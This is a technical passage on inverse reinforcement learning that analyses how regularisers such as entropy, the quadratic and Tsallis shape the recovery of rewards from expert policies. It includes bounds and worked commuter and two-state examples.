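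v(s) = ⟨π_s, q(s, ·)⟩ − Ω(π_s) = ⟨π_s, ∇Ω(π_s)⟩ + η(s) − Ω(π_s).

Solving this for η(s) and putting the result back into q(s, a) = ∇Ω(π_s)(a) + η(s) gives q(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) + v(s). Since q(s, a) is also r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)],

r(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Every compatible reward is therefore ψ_π plus a shaping term whose potential is the reward's own value function. For entropy regularisation, this is Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues. This decomposition also agrees with the general result of the last section, because Jeon and colleagues show that ψ_π is the gradient of the averaged regulariser f.

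Jeon and colleagues prove only that shaped versions of ψ_π are compatible, and leave open whether other rewards are too. Rolland and colleagues state that their results for entropy, which rest on the same decomposition, still hold when any strongly convex function replaces entropy. This is true only if the expert uses every action. For example, when the true reward was (0, 2) and the quadratic expert always took the second action, ψ_π is (−0.5, 0.5). The gap between its two values is 1, the smallest compatible gap, and no shaping can turn it into the true gap of 2.

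The operator picks the compatible reward with v = 0. If every state has value zero, the expert gains nothing by being in one state instead of another, and the action value is just the immediate reward. Selecting ψ_π thus treats the expert as if it cared only about the present step. Cao and colleagues find that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make the same assumption, that the demonstrator is myopic. These methods model the probability of a whole history as proportional to the product of the transition probabilities and the exponential of the history's total reward.

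Suppose the expert in the two-state environment is not myopic and its actual reward is the version with v = (0, 10). The operator returns log π, which gives both actions in state 2 a reward of −0.69. If the switch then breaks, so that both actions leave the agent where it is, the actions differ only in their immediate reward. In state 2, the expert's reward for "switch" is 9 higher than for "stay", so it will choose "switch" with probability 0.9999, whereas the operator's reward implies a probability of 0.5.

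The derivation of the divergence formula did not use the transition law, so an agent with the reward ψ_π and the same regulariser will follow π in any environment and under any discount factor. If roadworks double the length of the motorway journey, the prediction for the commuter stays at 80 per cent. The reason for wanting a reward was to transfer it to new settings, but a reward selected this way has no advantage over the cloned policy when the agent plans with the same regulariser.

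The operator returns the true reward only if the expert's value function is zero everywhere. If the value function is the same in every state, as it must be for the commuter, who has only one state, the operator returns the true reward up to a constant.

For some purposes the choice of v does not matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, if the transition law and discount factor stay the same, every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies. An engineer who wants to know which of two controllers the expert would prefer on the existing helicopter can use log π as the reward.

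### Anchoring the reward to something known

An observer who knows part of the reward can use it to determine v. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* considers conditions of the form

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s),

where ν is a reference policy and g(s) is a known number for each state. If ν always takes the same action, the condition fixes that action's reward, and the action is called an anchor. Economists often anchor on doing nothing, or on keeping to the status quo, and give it a reward of zero.

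Averaging the decomposition over ν turns the condition into an equation for v:

v(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(a|s) ψ_π(s, a) + γ E_ν[v(s′)].

This is the equation for the ordinary discounted return of an agent that follows ν and earns the first two terms at each step, so it has exactly one solution. The paper proves the result for entropy regularisation, where ψ_π = log π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a matching theorem and notes that the observer may instead fix the value of following ν from each state. The operator is a special case with ν = π and g(s) = Ω(π_s), which assumes that the expert's average reward in each state exactly offsets the penalty there.

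Anchoring can return the true reward, including its constant, if the anchor is right. In the two-state example, an observer who knows that staying earns −0.22 in state 1 and 0.31 in state 2 can use the equation to recover the expert's actual values. These are v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 10, the second from v(2) = 1 + 0.9 v(2). An observer who assumes that staying earns zero in both states is wrong about those rewards by at most 0.31, but gets v = (2.23, 6.93) and puts the reward for switching out of state 2 at 4.23 instead of 9.31. The error grows because a mistake about one step recurs at every later step, which can multiply it by up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in the value function.

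The demonstrations cannot reveal such a mistake, because every choice of g leads to some v, and every v gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. Support for an anchor has to come from elsewhere, such as a second dataset that records outcomes. In a simulation with 20 actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* combined 2,500 behavioural histories without rewards and a separate dataset of states and outcomes without actions. The average outcome in a state estimates the expert's average reward there, so it can serve as g with ν = π. With 5,000 outcome histories, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using an anchor action whose true reward was zero. With 100 outcome histories, the two did about equally well.

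An observer may have only the weaker knowledge, or assumption, that some baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) picks the reward that maximises the difference in return between the two. This excludes constant rewards, which make the difference zero. But all shaped versions of a reward give the same difference, so maximising it would not by itself stop an algorithm from alternating between two of them.

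### Measuring distance after removing shaping

The distance that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define ignores shaping, so the alternating algorithm counts as convergent under it. It is the quotient norm of the difference between two rewards, where the quotient norm of r is

‖[r]‖ = min over v of ‖ r(s, a) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] ‖₂,

or the length of the part of r perpendicular to all shaping terms. Measuring distance in this way requires no assumption about the expert's value function. With a steep regulariser, a learner that matches the expert's policy is at distance zero from the true reward. But the learner has then found a whole set of rewards that contains the true one, and cannot tell which member it is.

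The minimisation also suggests selecting the shortest compatible reward. Belomestny and colleagues likewise select a reward by least squares. In the two-state example, the shortest reward has v = (8.28, 7.81). All four rewards below produce the expert's policy.

| State and action | Expert's actual reward | Operator, v = 0 | "Stay" assumed to earn 0 | Shortest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.60 |
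| 1, switch | −10.61 | −1.61 | −5.62 | −0.36 |
| 2, stay | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2, switch | 9.31 | −0.69 | 4.23 | −0.33 |

Depending on which reward is selected, switching out of state 2 earns more than staying, less, or the same. There is no particular reason for an expert's reward to be the shortest one available, so choosing the shortest returns the true reward only by luck.

Distance in the quotient norm also depends on the transition law, because the shaping terms do. The distance between the expert's actual reward and the operator's is zero while the switch works. When the switch breaks, shaping can only add the same number to both actions in a state, and the distance becomes 9. An algorithm can therefore converge to the true reward in this norm and still predict badly in a new environment.

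### Averaging over the compatible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who must choose a policy for a new environment without an anchor or a second dataset. They choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the compatible rewards, because they think relying on an arbitrary compatible reward is too optimistic and guarding against the worst one can be too cautious. Return is linear in the reward, so the chosen policy is optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

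The set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so it has no average until it is restricted. Lazzati and Metelli show that if only rewards between −1 and 1 are kept, a reward drawn at random is more likely to produce some policies than others. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the advantage q − v. In the expert's environment, this gives an equal share of the rewards to every policy whose action probabilities stay above a chosen minimum. The shares may differ in other environments.

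For an expert with entropy regularisation that can reach every state, all compatible rewards have the same advantage, λ log π_E, so only v varies, over a cube centred on zero. The reward is linear in v, so the average reward is the one at the centre of the cube, where v = 0. After rescaling, this centroid is log π_E. Averaging over the compatible rewards thus selects the same reward as the operator, and it can equal the true reward only under the same condition on the value function. Lazzati and Metelli do not claim otherwise, and treat the uniform weighting as a way to make a decision, not as a belief about the expert.

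They use the centroid differently, however. Their agent maximises return without the entropy penalty, so it does not simply repeat π_E. In the expert's own environment, its policy is also optimal for the true reward without the penalty, because the two rewards differ only by shaping and scale. For a new environment, they simulated a 10-by-10 grid in which the four arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the same cells. This makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves. But if the expert pressed "right" only to reach a cell further along, the agent is now rewarded for pressing "right" even though it leads away from that cell.

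## Why strong smoothness carries convergence from policy to reward

Suppose an algorithm outputs ψ_π as its reward estimate for its current policy π. If its policies converge to the expert's, its reward estimates also converge as long as small changes in π cause only small changes in ψ_π. The policy converges by assumption and Ω varies continuously, so only the gradient of Ω could prevent the reward estimates from converging. Strong smoothness limits how fast this gradient can change. Strong convexity makes the optimal policy unique but does not provide this limit.

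### Two inequalities in opposite directions

Strong convexity sets a minimum on the change in the gradient. Zhou (2018), in *On the Fenchel Duality between Strong Convexity and Lipschitz Continuous Gradient*, gives a short proof. Take the condition D_Ω(p‖p′) ≥ (ω/2)‖p − p′‖² and add the same condition with p and p′ exchanged. The values of Ω cancel, leaving

⟨∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(p′), p − p′⟩ ≥ ω‖p − p′‖².

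The left-hand side is at most the product of the lengths of the two vectors (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Dividing by ‖p − p′‖ gives

‖∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(p′)‖ ≥ ω‖p − p′‖.

Policies with close gradients must therefore be close. The action values q = ∇Ω(p) produce the policy p, so the policy changes by at most 1/ω times the change in action values. *Online Learning* (2019) proves this for functions defined only on a restricted set, such as the set of probability distributions, so the result also covers policies that give some actions zero probability.

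The inverse problem needs the opposite guarantee, that close policies have close gradients. This is what strong smoothness provides.

| | Strong convexity | Strong smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ∇Ω | at least ω times the change in policy | at most L times the change in policy |
| What it makes continuous | the policy, as a function of action values | the gradient, as a function of the policy |
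| Problem it helps with | forward | inverse |

A regulariser can be strongly convex without being strongly smooth. Suppose the commuter dislikes departing from a habit of taking the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings. An observer might model this by adding |p − 0.8| to the quadratic regulariser, where p is the probability of taking the motorway. The sum is still strongly convex with ω = 1. Suppose also that a learner's p approaches 0.8 from alternate sides, taking the values 0.81, 0.799, 0.8001 and so on. The habit term adds 1 to the motorway's entry in ∇Ω when p is above 0.8 and subtracts 1 when p is below it. The motorway's selected reward minus the other road's is therefore 1.62, then −0.402, then 1.6002, and this difference never converges. Any difference from −0.4 to 1.6 would make this commuter choose the motorway on exactly 80 per cent of mornings.

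Duality does not show that a strongly convex Ω is also strongly smooth. If Ω is strongly convex, then Ω* is strongly smooth, and if Ω is strongly smooth with constant L, then Ω* is strongly convex with constant 1/L. (Han and colleagues give the constant for Ω* as L in their text, but their calculation uses 1/L.)

Zhou proves the statement about strong smoothness for functions that are smooth on the whole space, whereas policies must be probability distributions. With two actions and the quadratic regulariser, Ω* equals the larger action value minus ½ whenever the two values differ by 1 or more, so it is linear there and not strongly convex. Strong smoothness makes ∇Ω(π) a stable function of the policy, but it does not guarantee that the differences between the entries of ∇Ω(π) equal the differences between the expert's action values.

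### The bound on the selected reward

Write ‖x‖_∞ for the largest absolute entry of a list x, known as the maximum norm. Suppose that

‖∇Ω(π_s) − ∇Ω(π′_s)‖_∞ ≤ L‖π_s − π′_s‖_∞

for any two policies and every state s. Then the selected reward of every action satisfies

|ψ_π(s, a) − ψ_π′(s, a)| ≤ 2L‖π_s − π′_s‖_∞.

To prove this, split the operator into the gradient and a baseline, which is the same for every action in the state:

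ψ_π(s, a) = ∇Ω(π_s)(a) − b(π_s), where b(π_s) = ⟨π_s, ∇Ω(π_s)⟩ − Ω(π_s).

**Step 1: the baseline equals Ω\*(∇Ω(π_s)).** A convex function never lies below its linear approximation, so for every distribution p

Ω(p) ≥ Ω(π_s) + ⟨∇Ω(π_s), p − π_s⟩.

Rearranging gives

⟨p, ∇Ω(π_s)⟩ − Ω(p) ≤ ⟨π_s, ∇Ω(π_s)⟩ − Ω(π_s).

The maximum of the left-hand side over p is Ω*(∇Ω(π_s)) by definition, and p = π_s attains it. The right-hand side is the baseline, so the baseline equals this maximum, which is the state's value for an agent with action values ∇Ω(π_s). Subtracting the baseline makes the state's value zero.

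**Step 2: Ω\* changes by at most the largest change in any entry of its input.** Suppose q and q′ differ by at most δ in every entry. Since p is a probability distribution, ⟨p, q⟩ is at most ⟨p, q′⟩ + δ. This holds for every p, so the maximum that defines Ω\*(q) is at most Ω\*(q′) + δ. Swapping q and q′ gives the bound in the other direction.

**Step 3.** The gradient's entry for action a changes by at most L‖π_s − π′_s‖_∞, and by the first two steps, the baseline changes by no more than that. The selected reward therefore changes by at most the sum of these bounds, 2L‖π_s − π′_s‖_∞.

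The quadratic regulariser has L = 1. If the algorithm's policy for the commuter moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.72, 0.28), the bound is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

| | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.72, 0.28) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇Ω(π) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.02, −0.02) |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.2984 | 0.0084 |
| ψ_π | (0.41, 0.01) | (0.4216, −0.0184) | (0.0116, −0.0284) |

The largest change in reward is 0.0284. The rising baseline offsets part of the motorway's gain and adds to the back road's loss. Nearer the edge, the change almost reaches the bound. Moving from (0.98, 0.02) to (1, 0) changes the back road's reward by 0.0396, so no factor smaller than 2 would give a valid bound for every pair of policies. For the entropy regulariser, Jeon and colleagues find that the baseline is the same constant for every policy, so only the gradient contributes to the change in reward.

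If π_t converges to π_E in every state, the bound shows that ψ_π_t converges to ψ_π_E at least as fast, up to the factor 2L. Algorithms often measure their progress in other ways, which the bound can accommodate:

- *Bregman divergence.* Strong convexity turns a divergence of D into a Euclidean distance of at most √(2D/ω). The reward error is then at most 2L√(2D/ω), where L is the constant for Euclidean distance. With the quadratic, a divergence of 0.0000125 guarantees a reward error of at most 0.01.
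- *Occupancy measures.* In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every policy spends at least a fraction ν_min of its discounted time in each state. They prove that the difference between two policies in any state is then at most 2/ν_min times the difference between their occupancy measures, where both differences are sums of absolute changes. If ν_min is 0.01, the factor is 200. An imitator can therefore match the expert's occupancy measure closely while its policy, and the selected reward, are still far off in a rarely visited state.

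### The value function must converge too

An algorithm may report a shaped version of ψ_π instead of ψ_π itself. Its reward then has the form

r(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

If the policy changes from π to π′ and the value function from v to v′, while the transition law and γ stay the same, the triangle inequality gives

‖r − r′‖_∞ ≤ 2L max over s of ‖π_s − π′_s‖_∞ + (1 + γ)‖v − v′‖_∞.

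The factor 1 + γ allows for changes in v that reinforce each other. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, if v rises by 10 in state 2 and falls by 10 in state 1, the reward for switching out of state 2 rises by 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, even with the policy unchanged.

So if the policy converges, the reward converges if and only if v does, which includes the case where v is fixed. The condition on v is necessary because if the policies and rewards both converge, the shaping terms must too. From any state s, the discounted sum of these terms under any fixed policy is v(s), so a change of at most δ in the shaping terms changes v by at most δ/(1 − γ). Hence v must also converge.

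The anchoring rule satisfies this requirement because it computes v from ψ_π. Suppose the observer knows the average reward g(s) under a reference policy ν, and no entry of ψ_π changes by more than δ. Then v changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the reward changes by at most

δ + (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ) = 2δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is 20δ. For entropy regularisation, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the anchored reward is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the log-policy. The error in the reward is therefore a fixed linear function of the error in the log-policy, so it vanishes when the log-policy error does.

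Anchoring can still spread a small error to other states. Suppose the observer of the two-state expert assumes that staying earns zero in both states, and the estimated probability of staying in state 1 moves from 0.80 to 0.81. The policy in state 2 has not changed, so the operator gives the same rewards there. But under the anchor, v(1) falls from 2.23 to 2.11, which raises the reward for switching out of state 2 from 4.23 to 4.34.

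Choosing the shortest compatible reward also preserves convergence. This rule projects ψ_π onto the directions perpendicular to all shaping terms, and a projection never increases the distance between two vectors. However, an algorithm may use a separate regression to estimate the action values that determine v. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the reward error by one term for the error in the log-policy and another for the error in the action values. If the regression does not converge, the bound does not guarantee that the reward converges, however accurate the policy becomes.

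*Beyond Imitation* (2025) instead places a penalty on the reward itself, strongly convex with constant m. For each policy, the learner picks the reward that maximises the expert's return minus the learner's return minus the penalty. This reward differs from the equilibrium reward by at most 1/m times the distance between the occupancy measures of that policy and the equilibrium policy. The argument does not require Ω to be smooth, and the penalty leaves no freedom in the choice of v.

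But we learn little about the expert's preferences from this guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at equilibrium, so the penalty's gradient must be zero there. With the penalty ½‖r‖², the chosen reward is the expert's occupancy measure minus the learner's. This reward shrinks to zero as the learner comes to match the expert, whatever the expert's preferences are.

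### No regulariser is both steep and strongly smooth

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1. If u is the uniform distribution and Ω is strongly smooth, then for every distribution p

‖∇Ω(p)‖_∞ ≤ ‖∇Ω(u)‖_∞ + L.

The gradient therefore stays bounded everywhere, so Ω cannot be steep.

Losing steepness matters because it lets an observer identify the reward up to shaping. Strong smoothness guarantees that the selected reward converges, but not that its limit is a shaped version of the true reward. For example, when the true reward is (0, 2), a learner with the quadratic regulariser may pass through the policies (0.1, 0.9), (0.01, 0.99) and (0.001, 0.999) as it approaches the expert's policy of (0, 1). The gap between the two actions' selected rewards is then 0.8, 0.98 and 0.998, and it converges to 1, although the true gap is 2.

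A different choice of smooth regulariser would not remove the problem. In *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies*, Lin, Chen and Wang (2026) study decisions such as how much stock to order, but their regularised optimisation problem has the same form as the agent's problem in a single state. They prove that the regulariser must be strongly convex and steep if each input has a unique optimal decision and the map from inputs to optimal decisions is differentiable, Lipschitz, and one-to-one onto the interior of the feasible set. (A map is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input.)

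Here the inputs are action values, with one fixed at zero to remove the arbitrary constant. An observer who wants every difference in action values to produce a different policy, along with the other properties Lin and colleagues require, must therefore use a steep regulariser and give up strong smoothness.

### Regularisers compared

The Tsallis family makes it easy to compare these properties. Its members are

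Ω_q(p) = (Σ_a p(a)^q − 1)/(q − 1),

where q is now a positive number that sets the shape of the regulariser, not an action value. As q approaches 1, Ω_q approaches the negative Shannon entropy. At q = 2, it is twice the quadratic regulariser, apart from a constant. The second derivative with respect to each probability is q p^(q−2), which measures how fast that entry of the gradient changes. A positive minimum makes the regulariser strongly convex, and a finite maximum makes it strongly smooth.

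The constants in the table are for Euclidean distance. The last column gives the smallest difference in action value at which an agent with two actions stops using the worse one.

| Regulariser | Second derivative | Strongly convex | Strongly smooth | Steep | Difference at which an action is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | ½ p^(−3/2) | ω = 1/2 | no | yes | never |
| Entropy, q = 1 | 1/p | ω = 1 | no | yes | never |
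| Tsallis, q = 3/2 | 1.5 p^(−1/2) | ω = 1.5 | no | no | 3 |
| Quadratic | 1 | ω = 1 | L = 1 | no | 1 |
| Tsallis, q = 3 | 3p | only with two actions | L = 3 | no | 1.5 |

Ω_q is steep when q is at most 1, strongly smooth when q is at least 2, and neither in between. With three or more actions, q = 2 is the only value for which Ω_q is both strongly convex and strongly smooth. Above 2, Ω_q has almost no curvature when probability moves between two rare actions, so it is not strongly convex.

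Multiplying a regulariser by λ multiplies both ω and L by λ. A larger λ makes the policy less sensitive to action values, so a given error in the policy implies a larger error in the reward. Raising λ from 1 to 10 raises the quadratic's bound for a policy change of 0.02 from 0.04 to 0.4.

### What smoothness adds to continuity

Convergence requires less than strong smoothness. If ∇Ω is continuous at the expert's policy, then ∇Ω(π_t) converges to ∇Ω(π_E) whenever π_t converges to π_E, and ψ_π_t converges too. A differentiable convex function has a continuous gradient on the interior of its domain, so the selected reward converges if the expert uses every action and Ω is differentiable. The entropy regulariser with the commuter's policy of (0.8, 0.2) meets these conditions, even though no single L works for the entropy everywhere.

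The regularisers differ partly in how fast the reward converges. With the quadratic regulariser, reducing the policy error a hundredfold reduces the bound on the reward error a hundredfold. The Tsallis regulariser with q = 3/2 has the gradient 3√p, which is continuous at p = 0 but changes very fast nearby. Suppose the expert never takes the first of two actions, and the learner takes it with probability 0.01. The selected reward for that action is then off by 0.31. Reducing the probability a hundredfold, to 0.0001, reduces the reward error only about tenfold, to 0.03. With the entropy regulariser, the selected reward for an action the expert never takes has no finite limit.

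Smoothness also matters when the learner's policies are random, as when the algorithm learns from samples. Han and colleagues consider the expected distance between ∇Ω(π_t) and ∇Ω(π_E). They use continuity when π_t is close to π_E and the Lipschitz bound when it is not. They need the bound because even a rare policy far from π_E could otherwise add a lot to the expected distance.

For instance, suppose that in round t the learner matches the commuter's policy exactly with probability 1 − 1/t, and otherwise learns a policy that takes the back road with probability e^(−t). The expected policy error is below 0.2/t, so it goes to zero. But when the learner doesn't match the commuter, the entropy operator assigns the back road a reward of −t. This happens with probability 1/t, so the expected reward error approaches 1. Under the quadratic regulariser, the expected reward error is at most twice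 the expected policy error, so it also goes to zero.

For steep regularisers, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper obtains a rate by assuming that all rewards come from a bounded set. In their setting, this keeps every action probability above some positive minimum, and the gradients of the entropy and of the Tsallis regulariser with q = 1/2 are Lipschitz on the policies that remain. If every policy also visits every state often enough, they prove that

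(σ/2)‖[r] − [r′]‖² ≤ loss ≤ (1/(2η))‖[r] − [r′]‖².

Here the loss is 1 − γ times the regularised return that an agent with reward r′ gives up by following the optimal policy for r. The distance between rewards is the quotient norm, which is unaffected by shaping. The constant η measures the strong convexity of the averaged regulariser, and σ is a positive constant that depends on the problem.

The upper bound on the loss shows that similar rewards lead to similar performance. The lower bound shows that if the expert's policy is nearly optimal for the learned reward, the learned reward is close to the true one up to shaping. This guarantee is stronger than convergence of ψ_π to some limit, and it depends on the steepness of the regulariser. Under the quadratic regulariser, rewards of (0, 2) and (0, 500) produce the same policy, so the loss is zero even though the rewards are far apart, and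 the lower bound fails for every positive σ.

The guarantee can be very weak when σ is small. The σ that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee shrinks exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) for the entropy, but only as the inverse cube of the horizon for the Tsallis regulariser with q = 1/2.

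## Where smoothness fails: entropy and rare actions

Negative Shannon entropy has no smoothness constant L over the full range of policies, because its second derivative, 1/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. Doubling a probability p adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the gradient, whether p is a tenth or a billionth.

With λ = 1, the operator selects the reward log π(a|s) for the entropy. The error in this reward depends on the ratio between the learner's probability and the expert's, whereas the usual measures of policy error depend on the difference. The two kinds of error are similar for common actions but can differ enormously for rare ones.

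### Converging policies with diverging rewards

Suppose that in round t a learner's policy for the commuter is (1 − 1/t, 1/t). The policies converge to always taking the motorway. The gap between the two selected rewards is

log(1 − 1/t) − log(1/t) = log(t − 1),

which is 2.2 in round 10, 6.9 in round 1,000 and 13.8 in round 1,000,000. It grows without bound.

The selection rule determines which rewards diverge. The operator's reward for the motorway converges to 0, while its reward for the back road falls without limit. If the observer instead fixes the back road's reward at 0, the motorway's reward rises without limit. The shortest compatible reward splits the gap evenly between the two roads, so both rewards diverge.

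Under entropy regularisation, no finite reward makes it optimal to give an action zero probability, so the learner's rewards diverge as its policy approaches one that never takes some action. This happens when the model is wrong, for instance because the commuter maximises return alone, or when a short record contains no trips on the back road.

Rewards can also be far apart when the policies are close and both are possible for an entropy-regularised expert. For example, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the policies (0.99, 0.01) and (0.9999, 0.0001) is 0.0099. The reward gaps between the two actions are log 99 = 4.6 and log 9,999 = 9.2, so they differ by 4.6. Under the quadratic regulariser, the gaps would be 0.98 and 0.9998, a difference of 0.0198.

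This difference matters once conditions change. Suppose roadworks lower the motorway's reward by 7. A commuter whose gap was 9.2 still takes the motorway on 90 per cent of mornings, while one whose gap was 4.6 takes it on 8 per cent. An observer who confused the two would mispredict the route on about one morning in a hundred before the roadworks, and on most mornings after them.

For a fixed expert who uses every action, the selected reward still converges when the policy does, by continuity. But if we know only that the policy is within 0.01 of the expert's, we cannot tell how close the reward is unless we also know how rare the expert's rarest action is.

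### A floor on the action probabilities

The repair is to assume that no probability falls below some floor p_min > 0. Take two probabilities p ≥ p′ ≥ p_min. Then

log p − log p′ = log(1 + (p − p′)/p′) ≤ (p − p′)/p′ ≤ (p − p′)/p_min,

since log(1 + x) is at most x. The error in the log-reward is therefore at most the policy error divided by p_min. On the policies that respect the floor, the entropy behaves like a strongly smooth regulariser with L = 1/p_min.

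Lazzati and Metelli prove this as Lemma F.4, on the way to a guarantee for their reward centroid. They assume that the expert takes every action in every state with probability at least π′_min, a threshold the observer chooses. Their estimate of the policy is the observed frequency of each action, raised to π′_min wherever it is lower. Under these conditions,

max over s, a of |log π̂(a|s) − log π_E(a|s)| ≤ (1/π′_min) max over s, a of |π̂(a|s) − π_E(a|s)|,

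where π̂ is the clipped estimate. The rewards here are in units of λ, so in the expert's own units the bound is λ times larger.

The lemma as printed divides by the expert's smallest probability, π_min, but the proof only justifies dividing by the clipping threshold, π′_min, which may be much smaller. Suppose the expert's policy is (0.9, 0.1), the threshold is 0.01, and the second action never appears in the data. The clipped estimate is then (1, 0.01), and the largest policy error is 0.1. Dividing this error by π_min = 0.1 gives a bound of 1 on the reward error, but the actual error is log 10 ≈ 2.3. Dividing by π′_min = 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is correct but loose.

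Stopping one step earlier in the proof gives a tighter bound. If the policy error is at most ε, the reward error is at most log(1 + ε/p_min). For the policies (0.99, 0.01) and (0.9999, 0.0001), p_min is 0.0001. This bound gives log 100 ≈ 4.6, which is exactly the error in the rare action's reward, while the linear bound gives 99. The two bounds nearly agree when ε is much smaller than p_min, which is the case that matters for convergence. To get every reward within 0.1, a learner needs to estimate each probability to within about a tenth of p_min.

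### What the floor costs

A floor on action probabilities rules out experts who are nearly deterministic. With two actions and a floor of 0.01, an expert can take its preferred action at most 99 per cent of the time, so the action values can differ by at most 4.6λ. Even a floor this low is restrictive over long sequences of decisions. A pilot who cuts the engine with probability at least 0.01 at every step has at least a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps. Many experts avoid some actions far more reliably than that.

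Large action sets make the problem worse, because the floor cannot exceed one divided by the number of actions. With 1,000 actions, L is at least 1,000 even if the expert chooses uniformly.

If the expert violates the assumption, clipping still makes the reward converge, but to the wrong limit. Suppose the true gap is 9.2, so that the expert takes the second action with probability 0.0001, and the observer clips at 0.01. As the estimated policy approaches the expert's, the estimated gap settles at 4.6, half the true value. Similarly, for the sequence (1 − 1/t, 1/t), clipping holds the back road's reward at −4.6 from round 100 onwards. The quadratic regulariser also underestimated the gap, returning 1 when the true value was 2. Both methods stabilise the estimate by making large gaps indistinguishable from very large ones.

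If the expert gives every action at least the threshold probability, clipping never makes an estimate worse, because it only changes estimates below the threshold and moves them towards the expert's probability. A lower threshold is safer because the expert is more likely to meet this condition, but the guarantee weakens in proportion. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the constant in the guarantee from 100 to 1,000,000.

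### The effect of temperature

The weight λ on the entropy, which many authors call the temperature, affects both the floor and the error. Let d be the true reward gap between two actions that lead to the same next state. The expert takes the worse action with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(d/λ)),

and an observer who knows λ recovers the gap as λ log((1 − p)/p). A small error in p changes the recovered gap by λ/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Substituting for p turns this factor into

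λ(2 + e^(d/λ) + e^(−d/λ)).

The table gives its value for d = 2.

| Temperature λ | Probability of the worse action | Change in recovered gap per unit of policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000045 | 4,406 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 80 |

At low temperatures the worse action is very rare, and the factor grows exponentially in d/λ. At high temperatures neither action is rare, but the policy is so close to uniform that a gap of 2 barely affects it, and the factor approaches 4λ. The factor is smallest when λ is about 0.65 times the gap, where the expert takes the worse action 18 per cent of the time. It is therefore easiest to recover the reward from an expert who makes a moderate number of mistakes, and by far the hardest when the expert makes almost none.

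With more actions, Belomestny and colleagues derive a floor from the spread of the action values. If the best and worst action values in a state never differ by more than Γ, then every action has probability at least

1/(1 + (|A| − 1)e^(Γ/λ)).

Combining this with the bound above limits the reward error to λε(1 + (|A| − 1)e^(Γ/λ)), for policies that respect the floor.

A limit on the rewards does not by itself keep Γ small, because action values add up future rewards. In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out what floor such a limit guarantees. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, they show that the entropy-regularised policy satisfies

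π(a|s) ≥ exp(−2r_max/((1 − γ)λ)) / |A|^(1 + 1/(1 − γ)).

For two actions, γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the worst-case lower bound on each action's probability is about 10⁻¹² at λ = 1. It rises to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at λ = 2 and falls to 2 × 10⁻²¹ at λ = ½. The commuter's road choice never affects the future, so rewards of the same size would keep each probability at about 0.12 or higher at λ = 1.

The Tsallis regulariser with q = ½ has a guaranteed probability floor of 0.00026 in the same setting at λ = 1. Its gradient changes faster near zero than the entropy's, in proportion to p^(−3/2) instead of 1/p, but the higher floor more than compensates. At these floors, the factor is about 240,000 for the Tsallis regulariser and 10¹² for the entropy. The floors are only what can be guaranteed in advance, and the probabilities in an actual problem may stay far above them.

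### Which kinds of policy convergence control the reward

Algorithms differ in how they measure the learned policy's distance from the expert's. For example, an expert might choose between two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 while the learner takes the rare action less and less often.

| Learner's probability of the rare action | Total variation | KL(learner‖expert) | KL(expert‖learner) | Error in the rare action's reward |
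|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.13 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation and KL(learner‖expert) barely change over the last three rows, while the reward error rises from 4.6 to infinity. KL(learner‖expert) weights each log-ratio by the learner's probability, so an action the learner has stopped taking contributes almost nothing to the divergence.

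KL(expert‖learner) weights the log-ratios by the expert's probabilities and does prevent this. Suppose it is at most K in some state, and write p and q for the expert's and learner's probabilities of one action. Grouping the other actions together cannot increase the divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The second term is at least −p, so log(p/q) ≤ 1 + K/p. The learner's reward for the action can therefore be too low by at most 1 + K/p. In the second row of the table, this bound is 4.6, almost exactly the actual error.

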